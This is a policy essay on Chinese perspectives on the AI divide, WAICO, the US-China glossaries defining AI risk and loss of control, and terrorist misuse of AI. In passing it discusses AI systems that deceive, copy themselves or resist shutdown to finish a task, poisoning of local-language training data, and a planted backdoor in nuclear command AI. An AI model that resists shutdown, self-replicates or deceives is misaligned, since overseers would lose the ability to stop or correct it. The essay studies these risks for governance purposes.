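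Western writing on AI safety rarely treats unequal access to AI as a security risk. An exception is the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, which listed a global divide in AI research and development among its systemic risks. More often, Western authors treat poor countries' lack of AI as a development problem and the spread of powerful models as the security problem. Under the holistic national security doctrine, Chinese authors can easily treat both as security problems.

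### Huang Zhong's prediction of more wars

Huang Zhong's *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* (2019), the article that Renmin University's monthly reprinted, makes an early version of the argument. Huang, of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, starts with a forecast by the consultancy PwC of what AI would add to each region's economy by 2030. China would gain 26.4% of GDP and North America 14.5%, but Latin America only 5.4%, and Africa, Oceania and the poorer parts of Asia 5.6%. He adds that automation would destroy the advantage of cheap labour, which could be ruinous for some developing countries. He blames global capitalism for this, although the forecast gives China the largest gain.

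Huang's boldest prediction is that AI would make Western governments readier to attack technologically weaker countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. He argues that casualties and cost have been the main restraints on American and European military action since the Cold War, and that AI would reduce both, especially in wars against these countries. He also expects a global economic crisis around 2027, and he believes that capitalist powers start wars to shift the blame for trouble at home.

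In his account, AI does not change the nuclear balance, but the intelligence divide would encourage proliferation. A small state that can't match an AI-equipped army has a stronger motive to get nuclear weapons.

The argument about casualties is plausible, and Western critics of drones have made a similar one. But it isn't specific to the West. Russia invaded a weaker neighbour in 2022 and accepted enormous losses, and China would also risk fewer lives in a war if machines did more of the fighting. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 fits the prediction better, since the attackers used AI, but their use of it doesn't show that it made them willing to attack. Better evidence would be a government that had rejected a war because it expected too many casualties and changed its mind once it had AI.

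Huang uses the phrase "intelligence divide" in discussing political power. Data, chips and algorithms need huge investment and improve quickly, so the leading countries may take nearly everything. He expects Western governments to use automated accounts to spread division in weaker states, which could protect themselves only by cutting their networks off from the outside world.

### How exclusion becomes dependence

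Later authors say more about what countries are excluded from. According to Zhejiang University's *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究*, earlier digital divides were about internet access and the skills to use it, while the new divide also involves computing power, data, skilled workers and influence over the rules. Its causes lie largely outside the disadvantaged countries, in capital flows, geopolitical rivalry and technical standards.

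Zhang and Chen (2026), of Fudan University, give the fullest account of the resulting dependence in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, a paper on "sovereign AI", a government's effort to build and control AI within its own borders. They report that low- and middle-income countries have less than 6% of the world's computing centres. American companies made two-thirds of the leading language models, and Nvidia, also American, had about 95% of the market for the high-end chips used to train them. In Nigeria, over 70% of government departments and institutions kept their data on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms.

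The shortage of text in local languages is a less obvious weakness. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but they account for only 0.02% of internet content. Developers building a model for a local language must therefore use a lot of outside data, which gives attackers more opportunity to plant false or malicious material. Zhang and Chen take this point from *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Samuel Segun and colleagues.

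Some Chinese scholars also fear that Western governments could use supply chains as weapons by cutting off technology that other countries can't replace. Qin Beichen (2024), in *数字技术、权力失衡与全球南方产业发展的困境*, describes a dependence that can arise even if no government cuts off supply. Digital technology makes patents, trademarks and data more valuable, and these mostly belong to companies in rich countries, so manufacturers in poorer countries may remain stuck with the least profitable work.

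Most of this evidence shows that access to AI is unequal without showing that the inequality is dangerous. The Nigerian example comes closest to showing danger, because a foreign company, or a government with power over it, could interrupt the work of the state. A shortage of data centres makes a country poorer, but Zhang and Chen's figures don't show that it makes conflict more likely.

### Export controls and closed groups

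Export controls make the argument more political because a government then decides who gets the technology. An American rule issued in January 2025 and later withdrawn exempted 18 close partners and capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, could buy. Qi cites the rule as an American attempt to strengthen a one-sided advantage over China. The rule helped China's case because it also restricted many countries that had no part in the rivalry.

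Xiao Qian of CISS is more concerned about the controls' effect on cooperation. She writes that Washington increasingly justifies export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as national security measures. If governments see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, she argues, they will find it hard to work together on safety when they most need to. She doesn't address Washington's main reason for the controls, that the same chips can train military systems.

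In December 2025 the United States and six partners launched Pax Silica, a group meant to protect supply chains for chips and computing equipment. It had 25 signatories by September 2026, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Washington had also drafted but not yet sent a letter to make countries choose between this group and others. One Chinese commentator accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" across the world market.

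### Rules written by a few

Chinese authors also argue that rules made by a handful of governments and companies lack legitimacy. Han, Zhou and Xu (2024), in *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径*, write that developing countries are generally absent from discussions of AI governance, and that states are using the rules as weapons in their competition. In *全球人工智能治理的困境与出路*, Zhao Shenhong (2024) of the Central Party School blames the lack of a common framework partly on "bloc confrontation" by the United States and other Western countries. The title of Feng, Xue and Ma (2024), *全球人工智能治理：多元化进程与竞争性图景*, describes global AI governance as a "competitive landscape".

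Technical standards are a good example because few people notice who writes them. Zhang and Chen report that employees of companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM held more than 60% of the key positions in the working group for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The process was formally open, but taking part requires experts and money that many governments lack.

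This matters for safety because countries have little reason to follow rules they didn't help write, and a limit on dangerous models would work badly if dozens of countries ignored it.

Still, giving every government a say doesn't guarantee good rules. A large forum may agree only on vague principles, and a limit works only if the countries that build the most dangerous systems accept it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, for example, came from just two leaders.

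### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before. The initiative calls for caution in the military use of AI and for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that prevent other countries from developing AI, and calls for a stronger voice for developing countries.

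In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which means providing the training, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. The United States supported the resolution, which isn't binding. An American-led resolution that March had also called for closing digital divides. Governments therefore agree that the gap is a problem, and disagree mainly about whether American controls are making it worse.

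In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General Guterres present. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as outside the UN system.

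In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes how WAICO is meant to work. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation has three priorities: building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role in governance. Reducing risk is a general aim but not one of these priorities.

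WAICO had 37 members by early August and 38 by September, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Neither India nor Nigeria was on SESEC's August list. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. That was nearly four months after the ceremony, and China was the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). In August the organisation was still settling its leadership, so there is little practical work to judge.

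### What China gains

One objection is that this argument helps China sell its technology. WAICO's matching service could easily become a sales channel, since China is by far the strongest AI supplier among the members. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

*Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, is harsher, describing access to Chinese AI as a tool for long-term influence. Ukraine has reason to distrust WAICO, which Russia helped to found. According to a more balanced commentary in Asia Times, WAICO's training and seminars would fill a real gap, but the project is fairly conventional great-power diplomacy.

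China weakened its case against turning supply chains into weapons when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Zhang and Chen also call China a "natural member" of the Global South, the usual label for developing countries. That is true of its diplomacy, but unlike most other members, China has advanced models and chips to sell.

The "autonomy" that a state gains from sovereign AI doesn't necessarily extend to its citizens. Zhang and Chen base sovereign AI partly on the jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever decides in an emergency. They also want governments to ensure that a model's answers fit local culture and values, which could protect a small language or a religious minority but could equally justify censorship.

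Chinese authors can reasonably reply to the charge of self-interest that a buyer's problem can be real even if the seller profits from it, and that open models customers run on their own machines give the seller less power than a cloud service does. Zhang and Chen argue that a country needs control over the technology it uses but doesn't have to own every part of it.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) proposes a more practical safeguard. It recommends "non-lock-in" clauses in foreign cooperation agreements, so that a country isn't tied to one supplier. This applies to Chinese companies as much as American ones. A good test of WAICO would be whether its Chinese suppliers accept such clauses.

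### Access to what?

The safety objection is harder to answer, because wider access can also spread dangerous abilities. Xiao herself worries that small groups or individuals could acquire biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Zhang and Chen report that only 27% of countries in the Global South have a national AI strategy, and that none of these strategies covers AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons or the screening of synthetic DNA. They use this to show that developing countries need help, but a Western safety researcher could use it to argue for delaying wider access.

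Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify the kind of access they mean. A farming app or a translation model for a language with few speakers adds very little to the risk of catastrophe. Universities also need computing power for ordinary research. The difficult cases are the most capable models, especially those that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

In the CISS collection, Sun Chenghao suggests that sharing open-source technology and basic algorithms could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. In the same essay, he lists biosecurity and the use of AI by terrorist organisations among the dangers facing both China and the United States. He doesn't say which technologies would be too dangerous to share.

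Lack of access to AI can also reduce safety. Zhang and Chen cite an average of 3,153 cyberattacks a week on African organisations, and 4,200 in Nigeria. These figures cover all kinds of attacks, so they don't show how many involved AI or how many could be prevented by better access to it. But criminals can already download capable models, and a hospital without good defensive tools is an easier target.

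Capacity building could make wider access safer if it covers regulation as well as use. Cai and Guan write that signing up developing countries is easy, but real inclusion means those countries can evaluate models, supervise government purchases, build datasets and use computing power. Regulators who can test models are useful against both foreign influence and biological weapons. By this standard, the number of WAICO members, currently 38, matters much less than whether those members have such regulators in a few years.

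### What researchers in developing countries say

Some researchers outside the great powers share much of the Chinese diagnosis. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), which Zhang and Chen cite, the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares the power of Western technology companies in Africa with colonialism. She objects that African countries import, with little scrutiny, systems built around foreign values and interests. Chinese systems could raise the same problem. *Bridging the Gap between the North and South* (2024), a chapter in a collection published in Rio de Janeiro, comes closer to the security argument. It proposes fairer access and a multilateral framework for AI with civilian and military uses, partly to reduce international tension.

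Others are wary of both powers. A commentary in India's World says that Washington offers conditional access to AI, while Beijing offers it broadly and encourages countries to adopt Chinese models and standards. It concludes that both are pursuing geopolitical aims. Gabriel Merino, a researcher at Argentina's national science council, told Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that the United States, Europe and China have each developed rules to suit their own models. He thinks the American approach favours large companies, and describes China's as one of state control and public promotion.

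These are only a few views, and Chinese institutions chose some of them. Fudan Development Institute's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, for example, was unlikely to include a hostile expert. Government spending is probably better evidence. A report from the same Fudan centre describes Brazil's plan to invest 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, in AI over four years, and an Indian project to build datasets in more than 22 languages. Both countries want their own AI systems, although Brazil joined WAICO and India did not.

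Cai and Guan don't expect developing countries to become a united "third pole" in AI governance, because their resources, suppliers and preferred rules differ too much. In the short term, Cai and Guan think these countries are more likely to cooperate loosely on practical matters such as affordable computing power, local-language data and AI for public services.

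## Parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI risk

When Xi Jinping spoke of 失控 (loss of control) over AI in July 2026, foreign analysts had to guess what he meant. Chinese and American experts in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, run by CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had already spent years on problems of this kind. Each team has published a glossary of the terms the two sides use. Reading the glossaries together helps to separate misunderstandings that a better translation would fix from disputes that would remain.

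### Seven years of private talks

In July 2019, at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, Brookings approached Fu Ying about holding talks on AI and national security, Xiao Qian recalled in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round followed in October. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, remembered very low trust between the United States and China and a lot of talk about an arms race. He feared that two powers building military AI without a way to communicate could end up in a conflict neither wanted.

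The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, provided the money, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy helped, as did the dinners, but he gives most credit to an early exercise in which each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems fail. The memos made it harder for a military to use its rival's supposed ignorance of the dangers as an excuse to neglect its own safeguards.

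The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons and deliberately left unclear whether the country at fault was China or the United States. In some of the later games, Chinese and American players sat on the same team.

Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, leads the American side. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists the 14 members of the Chinese glossary group, who include two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology. Qi Haotian, Lu Chuanying, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting are also members, so the Chinese definitions come from some of the same people who write the journal articles.

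### From six terms to two lists

The participants noticed early that they lacked common definitions for basic terms. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared definitions of six terms, according to Brookings. The terms covered weapons systems in general, unmanned and autonomous weapons systems, the distinction between autonomy and automation, what makes a weapon lethal, and how people and machines interact. Each team brought definitions published by its own government's agencies. The teams didn't try to merge the definitions because they expected the result to be a "lowest common denominator".

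The American glossary, Brookings (2024), came out on 30 August 2024, and CISS published a Chinese counterpart with 26 numbered entries under the same five headings. The American experts relied heavily on Pentagon documents. The Chinese experts used a People's Liberation Army dictionary from 2011, national technical standards and a Chinese working paper for the United Nations. Where they had no official text, they wrote their own definitions, such as the entry on "intelligent weapons", which they compiled from two decades of Chinese scholarship.

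The two sides turned to risk at the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they proposed 20 risk-related terms there and then exchanged definitions for nine. Brookings added nine terms to its glossary on 15 March: catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional and unintentional escalation, out-of-control military crisis, strategic stability and dual-use technology. CISS released Part I a week later.

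The American and Chinese glossaries did not define "loss of control" until 20 January 2026, when Brookings added its definition and Tsinghua CISS posted the Chinese one. Li Qiang, a military lawyer at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry, a short bilingual paper titled *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI.

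### Five terms side by side

| Term | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator is able to override it | No one-sentence definition; China's UN position divides such weapons into "unacceptable" ones to prohibit and "acceptable" ones to regulate |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon | A human confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
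| Catastrophic risk | An event would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable | Official framework: AI could help terrorists to make weapons of mass destruction, threatening peace and security (no figure) |
| Existential risk | The same shares, applied to the whole world | Official framework: loss of control could threaten humanity's "survival and development" (生存发展; no figure) |
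| Loss of control (失控) | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | A system does not operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" (有效监督和干预) |

The Chinese wording on catastrophic and existential risk comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an official September 2025 policy document that Li quotes at length. The framework describes similar dangers but doesn't define either term. CISS's own definitions are in Part I.

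### The American numbers

The 20% threshold is extremely high. In a country of 300 million people, 60 million would have to suffer permanent harm, and in China, with about 1.4 billion, 280 million would. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic that killed five million Americans, it would be the deadliest disaster in the country's history, but it would not count as catastrophic because five million is only about 1.5% of the population.

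The infrastructure measure is far easier to meet. The damage has to be immediate, but the definition sets no minimum duration. In April 2025, a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for hours, stopping trains and disrupting phone networks. A cyberattack that did the same to half of a country's infrastructure for one afternoon would arguably count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Because meeting any one of the measures is enough, the same label could cover both such an attack and the loss of 60 million people.

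The American definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the world's population. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion is about 1.6 billion people. Toby Ord and other philosophers who write about existential risk usually mean human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The American threshold is far lower, though permanent harm to everyone in China, about 17% of humanity, would still not reach it. The usual Chinese translation, 生存风险, literally means "risk to survival", so a Chinese reader could easily assume that the Americans mean human extinction.

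The American team's footnote for the percentages cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about Pentagon planning in the 1960s. Under Robert McNamara, the Pentagon wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet surprise attack. Planners chose this level of retaliation to deter Moscow, and partly because extra warheads would have added little further damage, so it has almost nothing to do with how much harm from AI a society could survive.

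Still, anyone can check a figure and argue that it should be lower, which is difficult with a phrase like "survival and development". The American definitions also sensibly leave out probability. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, observes that there is no widely accepted method for estimating how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. Sun Chenghao, replying to her, agrees that there is too little data on real failures.

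### Problems of translation

Some of the differences are fairly easy to fix. In the 2024 Chinese glossary, "controllability" includes the ability to suspend or terminate an AI system. The American entry for "AI controllability" covers understanding, regulating and managing a system's decisions and output, while the ability to switch it off falls under "AI governability". Two negotiators could agree that military AI must be controllable and later find that only one of them took this to require an off switch. Listing the required abilities in both languages would solve this.

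The term 失控 needs more care because it can describe both machines and crises. The American team has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The entry covers both a technical chain reaction that governments can't quickly stop and a confrontation in which they no longer know which of their own actions will escalate it. An AI system could work perfectly and still contribute to the second kind of crisis. As with *anquan*, Chinese writers can avoid the ambiguity by adding a noun to say what is out of control.

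Even Li's bilingual paper differs between its two versions. The English version calls any situation below the "threshold" of control a loss of control. The Chinese version has no word for threshold and says only that falling short of control is loss of control. An American who read only the English might think CISS had a particular level in mind. The Chinese AI safety association's Paris document also uses "thresholds" only in its English version.

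### Problems of doctrine

The two sides understand each other's definitions of an autonomous weapon well enough, but the definitions have different purposes. The Americans took theirs from a Pentagon directive that regulates the department's own weapons, so their definition is neutral and covers a broad class. The Chinese took theirs from a diplomatic paper about which weapons to ban.

Under the American definition, a drone that circles over a battlefield, picks out radar stations and attacks them while an operator watches and can call it off is clearly an autonomous weapon. In China's scheme it would probably be an "acceptable" one, so a "ban on autonomous weapons" would cover it in the American sense of the term, but the ban China proposes would not. According to the Chinese glossary, Beijing wants to keep the ban narrow because autonomy in only some stages of an attack need not make a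 weapon indiscriminate, and a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. The glossary adds that an unacceptable weapon's traits are "not limited to" the five in China's UN paper, so the banned category might be even smaller than it looks.

"Meaningful human control" is not an official term in either country. The Chinese team describes it as a scholars' concept, and the American team borrowed its definition from a think tank. Pentagon policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

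The Chinese definition of this term looks stricter on paper. Many warships, including Chinese ones, carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot. A properly tested gun with an informed and well-trained crew could meet the American definition. It would not meet the Chinese definition, taken literally, because nobody confirms each target. But an officer who approves targets every few seconds without looking at the evidence does confirm them, which could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. The operators of Israel's Lavender system worked in much the same way.

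Sun sees the weakness in a test based on confirmation. He writes that in many systems the human role has shrunk to formal approval or "symbolic oversight", and that countries should have to demonstrate that human control is real. His position is close to the American definition, which suggests that the two countries' documents differ on this point more than their experts do.

The American and Chinese entries on "decision point" reflect different habits of command. The Americans define it as a moment when a commander or staff expects to make an important decision. The Chinese team had no exact equivalent and described a commander who receives an order, works out what his superior intends and then decides what his own troops will do. The difference matters for AI because a promise of human control means more if it specifies which human. The American definition of meaningful human control refers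 to operators, while the Chinese one mentions only confirmation by humans, who could be operators, generals or a president.

### Disagreement about risk

Both definitions of loss of control cover the most frightening case, an AI system that copies itself to other computers and nobody can stop, but they differ on more ordinary cases.

A strict reading of Li's wording would make almost any malfunction a loss of control. If a surveillance drone misread its instructions and circled the wrong town until its operator called it home, it would be out of control under the first half of Li's definition because it failed to do what people intended, but not under the American definition, because the operator could still direct it.

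Suppose an extremist uses a chatbot to design a chemical weapon. Tsinghua CISS includes this under loss of control, as a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. Americans would normally call it misuse, since the system is doing what its user wants. The difference is partly linguistic, because English speakers also talk about losing control of dangerous materials, but it affects what governments would do. The paper's measures against loss of control include limits on who may use AI for what, filters on a model's output, and regular testing by developers. A government could improve its filters and honestly report progress on loss of control without having done anything about systems that resist correction.

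The filters are also meant to ensure that output is "compliant" (合规). Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold official values, so a measure against loss of control can also serve as political censorship, which the American definition does not include.

The two sides also describe different causes. The American team mentions misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication. In the Chinese framework, AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for power. Many safety researchers think self-awareness is irrelevant, since a system could resist being switched off simply because that would prevent it from finishing its task. Engineers can already test whether a model deceives people or copies itself, as Shanghai AI Laboratory has done with replication. Nobody has a reliable test for self-awareness, so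 a regulator who waited for AI to become self-aware would probably act too late, but Li's definition doesn't require self-awareness.

This reflects a disagreement about artificial general intelligence, which has no entry in the American glossary. Ryan Hass, who moderated the 2025 webinar, said his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting attributed this to philosophy. She said Chinese tradition sees intelligence as something people accumulate through experience without ever reaching absolute truth, whereas Western thought allows for knowledge beyond experience and so makes a finished general intelligence seem achievable. I find this unconvincing. Locke and Hume were empiricists too, and modern AI learns from vast amounts of data. Andrew Yao, who also works in China, has warned that people could be eliminated. Differences in evidence and jobs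 seem a more likely explanation.

### The case for keeping two lists

Dong makes a better argument for the glossaries. When she joined the terminology group in September 2023, everyone agreed that AI risks had to be managed, but they kept having to ask which risks they meant. Some of the supposed AI risks were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. Comparing definitions gave the two sides something specific to discuss when the wider relationship was too tense for much else. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, quotes her as saying that the point is "understanding why we define things differently".

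Separate lists also mean that neither side has to accept the other's vocabulary. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises comments from May 2026 in which Cai Cuihong wrote that China would not be incorporated into risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A single glossary in 2024 would have immediately raised the suspicion that the US was setting the terms, especially if its thresholds had come from American nuclear planning.

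But two lists can leave a dispute unresolved. Each team writes down what it already thinks and the websites link to each other, but neither team has to concede anything. Dong's own work strengthens this objection. In the 2025 essay on Tsinghua CISS's website, she calls AI a "blank canvas" on which governments paint the risks that suit them. If she is right, asking each side for its own definition lets both keep the version they find most useful.

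Some of the publicity makes the work sound more finished than it is. There were two glossaries, although Xu's report for China Daily calls the result a "shared glossary". Forrest was also wrong to say at the webinar that the presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". In 2022, Tsinghua scholars had already proposed keeping AI out of nuclear command. According to Brookings, the dialogue's members had also agreed, before either glossary came out, that humans must make the final nuclear decision. Kahl said only that the principle had emerged in the dialogue and that the presidents later endorsed it.

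The participants seem to treat the lists as a beginning. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) reports that over 40 people met in Munich in February 2026, three weeks after both sides had published definitions. They worked on clarifying terms related to loss of control and discussed how to sort AI risks by level. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (July 2026), Hass said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others bring sudden progress. David Edelman, another American participant, said governments benefit because unofficial experts can try out ideas that officials can still disown.

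That freedom also lets governments disown a definition as easily as any other idea. Xiao has a more ambitious precedent in mind, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions. She asked why China and the United States could not do the same for AI. Ten years is a long time in this field, so a few terms that officials might need in an emergency would be a more realistic goal than a whole dictionary.

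### What a shared term would need

Such a term has to let two groups who distrust each other reach the same conclusion about the same event. Neither definition of loss of control does this yet. The American one does not specify what an operator must have tried before counting as "unable" to direct a system, and people can argue indefinitely over whether oversight was "effective" in Li's sense.

Both would improve with an observable trigger. One possibility is an AI system that keeps operating after an authorised person has ordered it to stop. An operator can record when the order was given and what the system did next. The detailed error logs Sun proposes would help, because he wants them to show where a system's decisions differ from what its operators expected. The other government would still have to rely largely on what it was told because, as Kahl points out, outsiders can hardly tell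 whether a drone or satellite contains AI, let alone whether it kept operating after an order to stop.

The trigger then needs a threshold, or it would include every program that freezes for two seconds. The American percentages wouldn't give early warning because they measure harm, and 60 million people would already have been permanently harmed by the time the threshold was met. The threshold should measure the failure itself. The two sides might agree, for instance, that a system counts as out of control if it has failed to respond to a stop order for ten minutes and is connected to weapons or a public network, or if it has copied itself to computers its owner doesn't control. Ten minutes is arbitrary, and far too long for some weapons, but officials in both capitals could tell whether it had passed.

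Li looks for a standard in international law, which has two tests for deciding when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as paying or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with an AI system. If a navy launches a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, it has overall control of the swarm but probably not effective control of each strike. The overall control test is useful because it would prevent the navy from blaming the algorithm. But it wouldn't establish whether the swarm was still responding to orders, because a navy can be fully responsible for an attack it cannot call off.

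Finally, the definition must include a translation that both sides approve. 失控 ("loss of control") alone is too broad. A narrower phrase such as 停止指令失效 ("failure of a stop order") would cover a system that nobody can switch off, which worries both teams, but not the extremist with the chatbot, the runaway crisis or the drone that returned when ordered. Any channel for reporting AI incidents would need terms of this kind, since each government has to know which events to report.

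The dialogue's members already write scenarios, so they could test a draft definition with little extra work. They could give the same 20 invented incidents to Chinese and American officials, each group working in its own language, and ask which ones meet the definition. If the two groups disagreed about the drone over the wrong town, the drafters could ask why and change the wording. If they agreed about the drone but disagreed about a model that had copied itself inside a company's own data centre, the problem would probably be the definition's threshold, which better translation could not fix.

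## Misuse by non-state actors and the official talks of 2026

The two glossaries differ on how to classify an extremist who uses a chatbot to design a chemical weapon, but neither government wants this to happen. Chinese and American experts discussed this kind of misuse in Munich in February 2026. In March, the Chinese team published six essays on it in Tsinghua CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Effects on International Security", 2026). In May, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the purpose of new official talks in much the same terms.

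### How terrorists and criminals could use AI

Xiao Qian sees four main areas of misuse: cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. A group can adapt an existing model instead of developing its own. Her best evidence comes from biology. RAND researchers questioned three models released in 2024 and found that they could give fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially available DNA. Xiao also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says that several companies could not rule out that their new models would significantly help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies added safeguards before release.

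Xiao admits that evidence of actual misuse is still preliminary. She also says that a model can't carry out or check a real chemical synthesis, so the user still has to do the laboratory work. But the models RAND tested were far weaker than those of late 2026, which probably give better guidance.

Sun Chenghao cites more real cases, though he calls terrorists' use of language models "scattered" and "experimental". After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Afghan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader reported the attack in the style of a television channel. Islamic State's media wing had published a guide to using generative AI safely in 2023.

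Sun's most striking case fits his argument less well. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after weeks of conversation with Sarai, a chatbot he had created as a virtual girlfriend. Sun treats this as the clearest warning so far about radicalisation by chatbot. But no terrorist group was involved, and Chail wasn't looking for technical help. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists would not have stopped him, but a companion app designed not to encourage violence might have.

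Lu Chuanying explains why non-state groups may be harder to deter than states. A government that used AI to crash another country's financial system would risk retaliation and damage to its reputation. A gang with an anonymous account risks much less, and the victims bear the damage. Lu thinks these groups will therefore try attacks that states avoid. His most alarming example is a group that plants a back door in the AI inside a nuclear command system and blackmails the government. He doesn't explain how the group would get access to such heavily guarded software.

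His worry about false-flag attacks is more plausible. Investigators can't reliably trace a model's output, so a group could make its attack look like another country's work. Xiao and others fear that one government may mistake another's malfunction for an attack, and a group could deliberately cause a similar mistake.

Qi Haotian argues that these dangers become serious mainly in combination. A tool that helps design a pathogen is very dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. Qi calls this "situational risk", as opposed to "capability risk". Governments can therefore reduce the danger without restricting the model, for instance by making DNA suppliers check their customers. This conclusion suits China, whose companies publish many open models, but a supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever chatbot the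 customer used.

### Who counts as a threat

Xiao thinks experts around the world now agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term risks, that weapons of mass destruction are a less likely but far more severe risk, and that people must keep "meaningful human control". She says they still disagree about whether to judge a risk by the intentions of those involved or by its effects on the whole system. She doesn't present this disagreement as one between China and the United States, but both of her examples of governments going wrong are Western.

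She says this disagreement has also led to the difference between "AI safety" and "AI security", which she has trouble expressing in Chinese. She translates "AI security" as 人工智能安全化, which contains the word for securitization and so already implies that someone is exaggerating a threat. When she mentions that Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed, she gives the same Chinese name for both the old and new titles.

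Xiao says the recent shift from safety to security has weakened international cooperation. Yet the British government said its institute's new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which are largely the dangers her essay discusses. An institute that concentrates on them should be a useful partner for China. Her objection makes more sense as a criticism of the American habit of treating every Chinese advance in AI as a security problem, and she asks governments to specify which AI risks really concern national security.

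A bigger problem is that Li Qiang uses "non-state actor" in its widest sense, to include companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and loose groups of hackers as well as terrorists. He also writes that non-state actors are almost incapable of using advanced AI responsibly. Taken literally, that claim applies to Alibaba and Tencent, whose safety measures he later praises.

Li's list of harms includes using AI to try to split the country, alongside terrorist attacks and interference in elections. Chinese officials could apply that first category to someone who uses a chatbot to write peaceful arguments for Tibetan independence, whom American officials would call an activist. Sun wants China, the United States and Europe to share models that detect extremist narratives, but they would first have to decide whose definition of extremism to use. A list of forbidden acts, such as making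 a pathogen or disabling a hospital, would be much easier to agree on than a list of dangerous people.

### What the essays would do about it

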